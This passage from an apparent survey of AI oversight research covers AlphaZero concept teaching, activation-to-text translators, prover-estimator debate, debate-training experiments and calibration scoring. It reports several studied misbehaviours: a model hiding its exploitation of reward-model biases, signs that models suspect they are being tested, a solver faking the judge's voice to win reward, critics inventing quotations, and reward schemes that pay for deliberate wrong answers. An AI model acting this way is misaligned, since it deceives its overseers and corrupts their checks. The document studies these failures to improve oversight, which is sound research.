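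AlphaZero's reasons are partly explicit. It can show the line of play it expects, and a grandmaster can follow every move. But the line stops at a position that AlphaZero rates as, say, slightly better for White, and that rating comes from patterns in the network.

Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. If z is the list of numbers that one layer produces for a position, and v is a list of weights, then v · z measures how strongly the concept is present. They looked for useful concepts in four steps:

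1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. Such positions probably call for something the program learned late in training.
2. They compared the line AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered. They then looked for a v with few non-zero weights for which v · z was at least as high along the chosen line as along the worse ones. For plans that prevent something, they reversed the comparison.
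3. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified the concept, and checked whether it then chose the stronger version's moves in new positions. As a comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games.
4. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human games.

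Step 3 eliminated 97.6% of the candidates and step 4 eliminated 27.1% of the remainder, so fewer than 2% survived. The team also tested the method on concepts that already have names, and it recovered some more reliably than others. In the layer they used most, the extracted directions gave the right ordering in 99% of new cases for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for a set of strategic themes, and 76% for concepts from the chess program Stockfish.

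Four grandmasters took part, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Each first tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The reported percentages correspond to the following numbers of puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying | Reported gain in percentage points |
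|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 |

Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All of them improved, though the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. Schut and colleagues acknowledged that the puzzles varied in difficulty. No comparison group tried both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines, so some of the improvement may have come from easier puzzles or from practice.

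The players' comments make it more believable that they learned something. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where a pawn can chase it away, then retreats it to a square it could have reached at once. The grandmaster moved it straight to the second square. AlphaZero's detour lures the pawn forward, which exposes the opponent's king and makes a later queen sacrifice work, though it seems to waste a move. After seeing the lines, the grandmaster called the move clever. The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before studying it, and solved two of four new ones afterward.

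Teaching failed for another concept, which involved valuing space and active pieces above material. A grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles rejected its move in a later one because the opponent could reply by trying to keep extra material. In the final round, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one. Schut and colleagues suggested that familiar strategies were still influencing the players' decisions.

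The players learned from the examples without anyone having to write down a rule, although the team did link some concepts to familiar ones such as "space" and "recapture". The result is therefore largely another pattern-based belief, now held by a person. This can still help with oversight, because a grandmaster who has learned a pattern can try it in new positions and notice when it conflicts with other things they know.

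The test measured agreement with AlphaZero, so a player who had learned one of its mistakes would also have scored well. This is a small worry in chess, where AlphaZero's results show how strong it is, but a doctor who learned to agree with a diagnostic model would need separate evidence that the model was right. The students were also among the best players in the world, and the team relied on their ability to generalise from a few positions. Most overseers will be much further behind the model they are judging.

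### Translating internal activity into text

Other researchers have tried to put a network's internal activity directly into words. When a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or part of a word). An activation contains information the model may use later, but a person can't understand the numbers by reading them.

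One way to translate a model's activations is to train a second model on examples with known answers. *LatentQA* introduced a method that trains a decoder on activations paired with questions and answers. Developers know the answers when they have planted the information themselves, for instance by telling the model to talk about quantum mechanics. The method is harder to use for knowledge that nobody planted, because developers have no known answers to train on.

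*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model to put activations into words without labelled answers. The method uses two copies of the model being studied. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a short text. The other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *natural language autoencoders*, explains that nobody can check an explanation directly because nobody knows what the activation encodes. The team therefore counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

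They measured accuracy with this score:

score = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 means that the text works no better than guessing the mean, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. Both copies first trained on another Claude model's summaries of ordinary text, which typically brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbaliser for texts that allowed accurate reconstruction, while the reconstructor learned to reconstruct more accurately from them. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

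This is a form of back-translation in which the verbaliser turns an activation into text and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation, so consistent mistranslations could also score well. If the verbaliser wrote "herring" for every salmon and the reconstructor read "herring" as salmon, the activation would still be recovered intact. Starting from ordinary summaries makes such private codes less likely. In early experiments without this start, some runs produced garbled text even as the score rose.

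Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was not relying much on exact wording or order. But these tests do not rule out that the texts use one topic, such as herring, to stand for another, because all three changes keep the topic the same.

### Testing the translations

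A better test is to edit a translation and watch what the model does. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends with a man grabbing a carrot. At the end of that line, the translations mentioned a rabbit, although the model had not yet written the word. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made related changes, such as replacing "carrot" with "cheese". They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activity.

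When the edit was applied strongly enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". If "mouse" had been a private code for some other animal, the model should have written about that animal instead. But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the completions were odd.

In a second experiment, the team changed a belief without supplying the words of the answer. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the team edited the translations to include a penalty for even numbers, the model gave odd numbers much more often. This suggests that the translations had captured something that influenced the choice. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the team could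 not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

Translations have also helped trace a learned pattern to its source. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Translations of its activations repeatedly mentioned the idea that the user's first language was Russian, even before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The team suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. Training doesn't record how each example changed the weights, but the translations gave the team a good idea of what to look for.

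Individual claims in the translations are often false. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were true more often than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even though the reconstruction score rose.

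A reader can check a claim about a passage against the passage itself, but cannot check a claim about what the model was thinking this way. The verbaliser that translates activations into text is itself a language model, so it may add inferences that the activation does not contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues indirectly tested one such claim, that a model suspects it is being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if any of the 50 translations showed suspicion.

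By this measure, suspicion appeared in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the models never expressed it in writing. It also appeared in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%), both about designing evaluations. Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic tended to lower the rate, as expected if the measure tracks a real belief. But in a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the translations showed less suspicion than the model had openly written. The team concluded that the measure is useful for comparing conditions but does not give the probability that a model believes it is being tested.

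### How far developers can rely on the translations

An auditing exercise gives a better idea of the practical value. A Claude model, acting as the auditor, investigated another model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score answers during training. The target had learned of 52 invented biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and had been trained to act on 47 of them and to hide this. The auditor had to discover that the target knew it was exploiting such biases.

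According to Anthropic's research page as quoted by Machine Herald (2026), the auditor succeeded in fewer than 3% of trials without translations or access to the training data. With translations, it succeeded in 12% to 15%. The result also depended on which layer the team translated. Translations from a later layer often mentioned particular biases, but not the link to reward models that explained those biases.

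The tool also takes a lot of computation. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so translating every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered it impractical to translate the whole of a transcript longer than roughly 10,000 tokens. For longer transcripts, an overseer has to choose which parts to examine and may miss the part that matters.

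Developers still have a growing need for such tools. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to work that can help with safety within 18 months. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that it had become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring tools that inspect a model's activations directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggested using translations to generate hypotheses about a model's behaviour, then testing them with other methods. They advised scepticism about individual factual claims in the translations.

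### Finding out what is missing

The three approaches leave different things unwritten, and each has its own warning signs.

| Approach | What people can inspect | What stays unwritten | Signs that something is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt optimisation | The instructions that earned the most reward | Knowledge and habits the executor already had | Reinforcement learning earns more, or a behaviour continues after people delete its description |
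| AlphaZero's concepts | Example positions and lines of play | The general rule, and why the final positions are good | Players choose different moves in new puzzles |
| Translated activations | A short text about one moment of processing | Details lost in translation, and the evidence behind a belief | Reconstruction is poor, or edits do not have the expected effect |

These signs can show that something is missing without showing what it is. A score of 0.7, for example, means the reconstruction leaves 30% of the variation in the activations unexplained, but that 30% could be unimportant detail or the one fact an overseer needs. The score is also an average over a large body of text, so if a hidden trigger affected only one passage in a million, leaving it out of the translations would hardly change the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raised the related worry that a model may be unable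 to put such a trigger into words, even when other methods can detect it.

Even a perfect translation would describe only what a model represents at one point. For a model that reads chest scans, the translation might be "probably a tumour". If this differed from the model's answer, it could help an overseer catch a human simulator. But the translation would not contain the thousands of earlier scans that make the belief reasonable, so the overseer would still need another way to judge whether the model is right.

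## Prover-estimator debate, which puts probabilities on subclaims

Debate can help an overseer judge whether a model's belief is true, but only if an honest debater can locate the flaw in a bad argument. Obfuscated arguments prevent this. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2025 and revised in July 2026, removes the need to locate the flaw. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is. If a dishonest prover hides a flaw where neither debater can find it, the estimator can spread its doubt over all the subclaims and still come out ahead on average.

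Three members of the team had already avoided obfuscated arguments with doubly-efficient debate, a 2024 protocol in which debaters must write out the complete argument. Under that protocol, an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computing, and a dishonest one gains nothing from having exponentially more. In prover-estimator debate, the debaters again follow one path through a much larger argument.

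### The protocol move by move

Suppose the question is whether a drug lowers blood pressure.

1. The prover answers yes or no. The estimator states the probability that the correct answer is yes. A random draw turns that probability into a yes or a no, and the prover earns a small starting reward if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
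3. The prover splits the claim into subclaims that together would settle it, such as "trial 7 was sound and found an effect".
4. The estimator gives every subclaim a probability, and may say that some of them stand or fall together.
5. These new probabilities imply a probability for the claim. If it differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the prover named, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses by the same measure.
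6. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the debaters return to step 2.
7. In the last round, a human judge decides whether the current claim is true, and this verdict takes the place of the new probabilities in step 5.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover chooses which subclaim to dispute, so it has to find a mistake. In earlier protocols, the opponent made that choice.

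Suppose the drug works, all 21 trials behind it are sound, and any 11 of them would establish the effect. A dishonest estimator gives the claim a probability of 30%, and the prover replies that this is too low. If the estimator gives the trials realistic probabilities, they contradict the 30% and the prover wins. To avoid that, the estimator must claim a 70% chance that at least 11 trials are unsound, which requires giving at least one trial a probability of about 63% or lower of being sound. The prover picks that trial and again says "too low".

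The error has shrunk from 70 points to about 37, but it can't reach zero, and in the last round the estimate is checked against the judge's verdict. The rewards grow each round by the largest factor by which an error can shrink, so the estimator gains nothing by delaying when the prover catches the error.

### Winning without finding the flaw

Suppose a lying prover supports a false claim with 20 steps, all of them necessary. Exactly one step is false, and neither debater can tell which. In ordinary debate, the opponent has to attack one step and picks the wrong one 19 times out of 20. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator gives each step a 95% probability of being true and states that exactly one is false, which makes the probability of the claim zero.

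The prover has to name a mistake in these figures. It can pick a step and say that 95% is too low. In 19 cases out of 20 the step is true and the prover gains 5 points, but in the remaining case the step is false and it loses 95, so on average it gains nothing. Because the estimator put the claim at zero, the prover also misses the starting reward an honest prover would have earned.

If the prover knew which step was false, it could pick a different one and gain 5 points every time. So the estimator has to know whatever the prover knows. A reader raised this point in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plain-language summary of the protocol. Irving answered that the two debaters are supposed to share heuristics, as two copies of one model would. A much stronger or very different prover could find arguments that the estimator cannot defend against.

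The general proof covers any strategy the prover might use. The estimator needs only to give the subclaims probabilities that the prover cannot, on average, tell apart from the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct such probabilities by starting from a uniform guess and adjusting it whenever a test based on the prover's abilities detects a difference from the truth. Each adjustment removes the detected difference, and they show that only a limited number of adjustments can be necessary.

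Nobody can run this procedure, because it uses the true answers. It proves that a good estimator of limited size exists, but training still has to find one. The bound on the estimator's size also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is about 33,000 for 5 subclaims and about 10^18 for 20, so the guarantee is useful only if the prover splits each claim into a few subclaims.

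The result has two parts, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest prover can secure a certain reward against any estimator if it can answer every subclaim in its argument and the argument is stable, as defined below. Soundness means that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator with somewhat more computing power that keeps the prover's average reward close to what its correct answers alone would earn. Soundness holds even when the argument is not stable.

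Both halves concern averages over many debates, so the payoffs favour honesty in the long run, but a judge who watches a single debate may still see the wrong side win. Soundness also assumes that the estimator has adapted to the prover's current strategy, so the team recommends several training updates to the estimator for each update to the prover.

### Stability in numbers

An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its parts cannot change the conclusion much. The table compares three arguments when the estimator lowers the probability of every part by two points.

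| Argument | Probability of each part | Probability of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 20 independent steps, all necessary | 99% | 82% |
| The same, two points lower | 97% | 54% |
| Majority of 21 independent pieces of evidence | 90% | above 99.9% |
| The same, two points lower | 88% | above 99.9% |
| Majority of 21 pieces that share one source | 90% | 90% |
| The same, two points lower | 88% | 88% |

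In the chain of steps, a doubt too small to argue about reduces the conclusion from probable to roughly even odds. The same doubt hardly changes a conclusion based on the majority of independent pieces of evidence. When all 21 pieces come from one source, they are right or wrong together, so the conclusion is no more reliable than that source.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number, ρ. If the estimator's probability for every subclaim is within ε of the truth, its probability for the conclusion must be within ρ × ε of the truth. When a conclusion needs all 20 of its steps to hold, ρ is 20, because an estimator can set each step's probability one percentage point too low, treat the added failures as never overlapping, and so lower the conclusion's probability by 20 points. When a conclusion needs only a majority of 21 pieces to hold, ρ is 21/11, or about 1.9, because at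 least 11 pieces must fail together for the conclusion to fail.

This number also determines how much training the protocol needs. If an opponent picked subclaims at random, exposing a flaw would take on the order of q^d debates of d rounds each. Prover-estimator debate needs on the order of ρ^d. When a claim depends on a majority of 21 pieces and each debate has three rounds, that is about 7 debates instead of 9,261, ignoring constant factors. For a chain of necessary steps, ρ equals q, so the protocol offers no reduction.

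An honest prover with a delicate argument can therefore lose. Even if all 20 steps of a proof are true, the estimator can put each step at 95% and the conclusion at zero, and the prover can show an error of only five percentage points in any one step. The estimator would respond to an obfuscated argument in the same way, so the protocol rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety.

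They hope that most problems are of two kinds. Mathematical claims depend on every step being correct, so a developer could demand a proof that a program such as Lean can check. For scientific claims that rest on noisy evidence, the developer could use prover-estimator debate. Nobody has shown that the problems people care about divide this way, and an engineering forecast may well need both a precise calculation and noisy evidence.

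### An error in the first version

The main theorem in the first preprint contained a mistake, which came from the definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed it, and became co-authors. The original definition limited changes in each subclaim's conditional probability, which is its probability given how the earlier subclaims had turned out. The corrected definition instead limits changes in the marginal probability, which isn't conditioned on the other subclaims.

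In the example of the 21 sound trials, suppose the estimator assigns a 90% chance to all the trials being sound and a 10% chance to a shared fault that makes them all fail. Its probability that any one trial is sound is then 90%, only 10 points from the truth. But its probability that the second trial is sound, given that the first has failed, is 0%, which is 100 points from the truth. The original definition ignored such estimates because it considered only small changes in the conditional probabilities. Yet this estimate lowers the probability of the conclusion to 90%, whereas independent doubts of the same size would leave it above 99.9%.

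The corrected definition allows for errors that occur together, but the trade-off is that an error can grow by the factor ρ at each level of the argument. The original definition required errors to shrink as they moved up the levels.

### Can a judge tell whether evidence is independent?

ρ is close to 2 for the 10,000 weak observations, because someone would have to reverse about half of them to bring the odds back to even. By this measure, a well-supported pattern suits the protocol better than a proof does.

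The other conditions are harder to meet. The prover must be able to answer every subclaim, and the judge must be able to decide the last one. Single observations fail these conditions for the same reasons as in ordinary debate, so the prover would have to offer larger pieces of evidence. A radiologist might cite the shadow's edge, its growth since last year and the patient's history of smoking, and a judge could form a view of each.

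Three pieces of evidence support a claim more strongly than one only if each can be wrong without the others being wrong. Brown-Cohen and Irving left open whether a human judge could accurately tell if three pieces of evidence are independent. The first preprint included a theorem that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. The revised paper omits that theorem and lets an argument count as stable without independent evidence, but a judge still needs to know whether the evidence is independent to decide how much it proves.

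*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a 2026 post by an independent student who asked others to check the reasoning, works out how severe this problem can be. In its example, a hidden blind spot makes all the evidence fail together. Each piece has the same error rate it would have if it were independent, so a judge who checks pieces one at a time sees nothing unusual. But the chance that the majority is wrong stays at the error rate of a single piece, however many pieces the prover adds.

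Much weaker links also do damage. If the errors of any two pieces have a correlation of c, then n pieces are worth only about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.01, a hundred pieces are worth 50, and no quantity of evidence is ever worth more than 100. Applied to the 10,000 weak observations, the formula reduces them to about 99. The odds would then fall from 22,000 to 1 to about 1.1 to 1, which is hardly better than a guess. Data that came from the same hospital, website or measuring instrument could easily have a correlation of that size.

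As a partial defence, the post suggests auditing many past debates to estimate the correlation, calculating the worst failure rate consistent with it, and refusing to rely on evidence for which that rate is too high. However, a dishonest prover could build up a clean record first. The post criticises the theorem that the revision dropped, but its arithmetic applies to anyone who adds up evidence without knowing where it came from.

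In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) suggest that an AI is more likely to outdo people because it has learned facts about the world that people have not than because it computes more. AlphaFold, for example, seems to solve a problem that is intractable in the worst case, probably because it has learned which cases occur in nature. Most of the theory of debate assumes that the AI's advantage is greater computation, and they think this is the wrong advantage to focus on.

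Lechner and colleagues also dropped the assumption that debaters know in advance how the judge will rule. In their model, debaters have to learn this from successive verdicts. In some problems, debaters who oppose each other never learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. In ordinary online learning, a learner's error rate can fall to the error rate of the feedback. For debate, they constructed problems in which every wrong verdict leads to many mistakes by the learner, and the number of mistakes per wrong verdict can be made arbitrarily large. A judge who has to guess whether evidence is independent will presumably give some wrong verdicts.

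### Barnes's objection

Barnes admired the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. In the discussion beneath Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, she wrote that the protocol does not solve the examples she and Christiano had given. Her concern had always been completeness, because a judge who ignores every argument that might be obfuscated will not be fooled but will also lose the honest arguments that look the same. She wanted a way to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and thought the paper's title, which promises to avoid obfuscation, was a little misleading.

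She pointed out that the stability condition rules out any argument in which errors can build up, including a proof that needs every step. The correction relaxes the condition by letting errors grow by a fixed factor, but the protocol still doesn't help with a long chain of necessary steps.

Barnes saw two reasons for hope. First, obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, because debaters may usually have a compact and stable argument for whatever they know. The honest side in her physics debates might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence. But translation from an unknown language seemed to her a clear case where debaters would lack such an argument. Second, researchers might find a protocol for identifying when debaters would know where any flaw was. Even such a protocol would leave out beliefs for which a model has no argument that people can understand.

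Irving agreed with her assessment. He wanted more experiments with people, and data sets built to provoke obfuscated arguments, because he thought later studies had been too weak to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, was less ready to concede. He thought the result should change the minds of the many people who knew about obfuscated arguments but had not realised that a protocol could be sound despite them.

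Pfau proposed a test that comes close to pattern-based belief. The debaters can see a textbook's proof of a theorem, but the judge can't, and they debate whether the proof uses a certain other theorem. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so checking its steps doesn't show whether it is the textbook's proof. The honest debater has to argue about which proof is more natural, which is a matter of mathematical taste. Pfau did not know what independent evidence for such a judgement would look like.

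Another reader asked what happens if judges have a consistent bias, such as doubting every claim that sounds negative. The prover writes the subclaims, so it could word them to exploit the bias, which Irving called a big issue. The estimator's probabilities do not correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

### A first attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on the protocol, using questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. The prover and the estimator started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Training updated the estimator every iteration to bring its probabilities closer to the truth, and updated the prover by reinforcement learning every fifth iteration. Larger language models stood in for the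 human judge.

Neither role learned much in up to 100 iterations. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate, the subclaims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them probabilities close to 50% even though it had access to the passage.

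Guan and Hou concluded that the failure was structural, arguing that rewards that favour honesty in theory may not produce it when models learn by small adjustments. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because the prover hardly changed from the model it started as, so the experiment shows little about what a trained prover would do. They acknowledged that the models were small, the trees shallow and the verdicts noisy, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. Still, putting sensible probabilities on loosely worded claims is difficult in itself. The estimator failed to learn to do it even though it trained on verdicts about individual subclaims, which made its task easier than in the real protocol.

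### Training on simpler debates

Training has gone better with debates that do not use probabilities. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that judges became 4 percentage points more accurate after debaters trained against copies of themselves. Two studies in 2026 used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with one role solving the problem, another criticising the solution, and a weaker model judging.

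Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report the larger one in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdicts supply the reward. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as both solver and critic, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge gave eight verdicts on whether each solution's final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favor, and the critic's was the remaining share. Except in one comparison run, the team used the right answers only to measure the results.

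| What supplied the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who saw only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also saw a critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by only two points, which closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers. The team cared more about what happened after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by writing comments in the voice of the judge or the critic. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters for tasks without known answers, where a developer can't measure accuracy to decide when to stop training.

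In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict it.

When the team weakened the judge by taking away its reasoning, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply nearly restored the accuracy that the stronger judge had achieved without a reply. When a single solver set out its work in numbered steps, which should have made checking easier, its accuracy peaked lower than without the steps and then fell quickly.

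In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explained that they tolerate a critic that bluffs because, after training, developers keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compared the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. But they admitted that the critic fell short of this ideal, since it relied on bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge find against the solution.

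In the other 2026 study, which Kenton and colleagues describe as concurrent work, Wells and colleagues had more trouble with the critic. They trained a Qwen model on a standard set of mathematics problems. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge became easier to fool as training went on. The model could already solve most of the problems, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that this is why Wells and colleagues limited how much it could reason.

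### Evidence from outside mathematics

A mathematical solution is an explicit derivation, or at least its author can write one. In the DeepMind runs, one of the critic's two main strategies was to point to a step the solver had skipped, which the judge could then examine. But a critic that senses a forecast is wrong has no skipped step to point to. Kenton and colleagues expect that judges will find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones when they have nothing like this to check.

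One of their side experiments suggests how hard this is. They first trained the critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, using the correct answers as a reward, and it learned to do this well. When they then rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict, it improved only slowly. Even in mathematics, a model can learn to recognise a wrong solution well before it learns to persuade a judge.

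It is also unclear how much the contest itself contributes. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by having models write many solutions and critiques for each of 28 questions about code, logic puzzles and formal proofs, then selecting those that did best with the judge. Adding a critique mostly led to better solutions, but selecting the strongest critiques made no measurable difference. In the DeepMind runs, by contrast, a critic that did not train alongside the solver gave little or no benefit. Arcadia Alignment may have seen less need for a critic that adapts because choosing among answers to one question cannot develop a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge.

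The judge also has to check the critic's objections. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared five pairings of models on code and logic tasks, without training them. A critic helped in three pairings, where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken, treating its opinion as testimony. When an objection rests on learned patterns, the critic's testimony may be the only evidence the judge has.

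*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on factual claims about little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing from a single adviser, who might be arguing for either statement, did not help. The improvement from debate is encouraging because the questions were not mathematical, but 57.6% is still close to the 50% expected from guessing.

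Debate helped AI judges less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the drop was not statistically significant. Developers who train by debate will mostly have to use AI judges, because people cannot read the hundreds of thousands of debates that training requires.

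## Scoring a model's probabilities against outcomes

An overseer who can't assess a model's argument about a future event can wait and see what happens. This makes forecasting a natural test case for pattern-based beliefs. The model gives a probability without having to supply a derivation, and the overseer later scores it against the outcome. Christiano's proposal for learning the prior also began with forecasting, but it needed lessons that people could read, whereas scoring needs only the probability and the outcome.

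Scoring judges a model's reliability from its track record, but it reveals little about any single belief. If a model gives a drug trial a 70% chance of success and the trial fails, the forecast may still have been good, because about three in ten trials with that chance should fail. The overseer has to look at many forecasts together. Even if 70% is accurate, 100 such forecasts could easily produce anywhere from 61 to 79 successes. Measuring the success rate to within three percentage points takes about 900 forecasts.

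### Calibration and proper scoring rules

A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability turn out to be true, and likewise for every other probability. Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort the forecasts by probability into groups, usually ten, and find the gap in each group between the average forecast and the share of claims that were true. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

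A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything useful. Suppose half of a set of claims are true. Someone who answers 50% to every claim is perfectly calibrated. So is someone who gives 90% to half of the claims and 10% to the rest, if the claims come true at those rates, but this second forecaster has largely separated the true claims from the false ones. The Brier score captures the difference. It is the average of

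(q − y)²

where q is the stated probability and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25, while the forecasts of 90% and 10% score 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.

The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they really hold. For the Brier score, the proof takes one line. If the forecaster believes the probability is p and states q, the expected score is

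p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster's choice of q affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p. The table shows the scores that someone who believes a claim is 70% likely can expect from various forecasts. The last column uses the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is not a proper scoring rule.

| Stated probability | Brier score | Log score | Plain distance |
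|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.500 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.420 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.340 |
| 99% | 0.29 | 1.39 | 0.304 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.300 |

Suppose a model believes a claim is 70% likely to be true. If it is scored by the absolute difference between its stated probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), it gets the best expected score by stating 100%. The expected Brier and log scores are both lowest when it states 70%. The log score can penalize exaggeration much more heavily because it has no upper limit, while the Brier score for a single forecast can't exceed 1.

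### Training models to state their confidence

Language models had some calibration before anyone trained them for it. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that Anthropic's larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the questions listed lettered options. The team also trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. On new kinds of task, these predictions were still somewhat informative but poorly calibrated.

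Later training methods made confidence less reliable. Developers who train a model to reason usually reward correct answers and nothing else, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and a confident mistake costs no more than a hesitant one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give a confidence q with each answer and used this reward:

reward = 1[correct] − (q − 1[correct])²

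Here 1[correct] is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.01 at 10%.

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The model does best by choosing the answer with the highest p and stating q = p. A reward based only on the Brier score would not encourage the model to choose the answer most likely to be right, because it could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

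The log score would cause a similar problem even when combined with the reward for correctness. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would receive 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would receive 0. The model would get a higher average reward by being wrong on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

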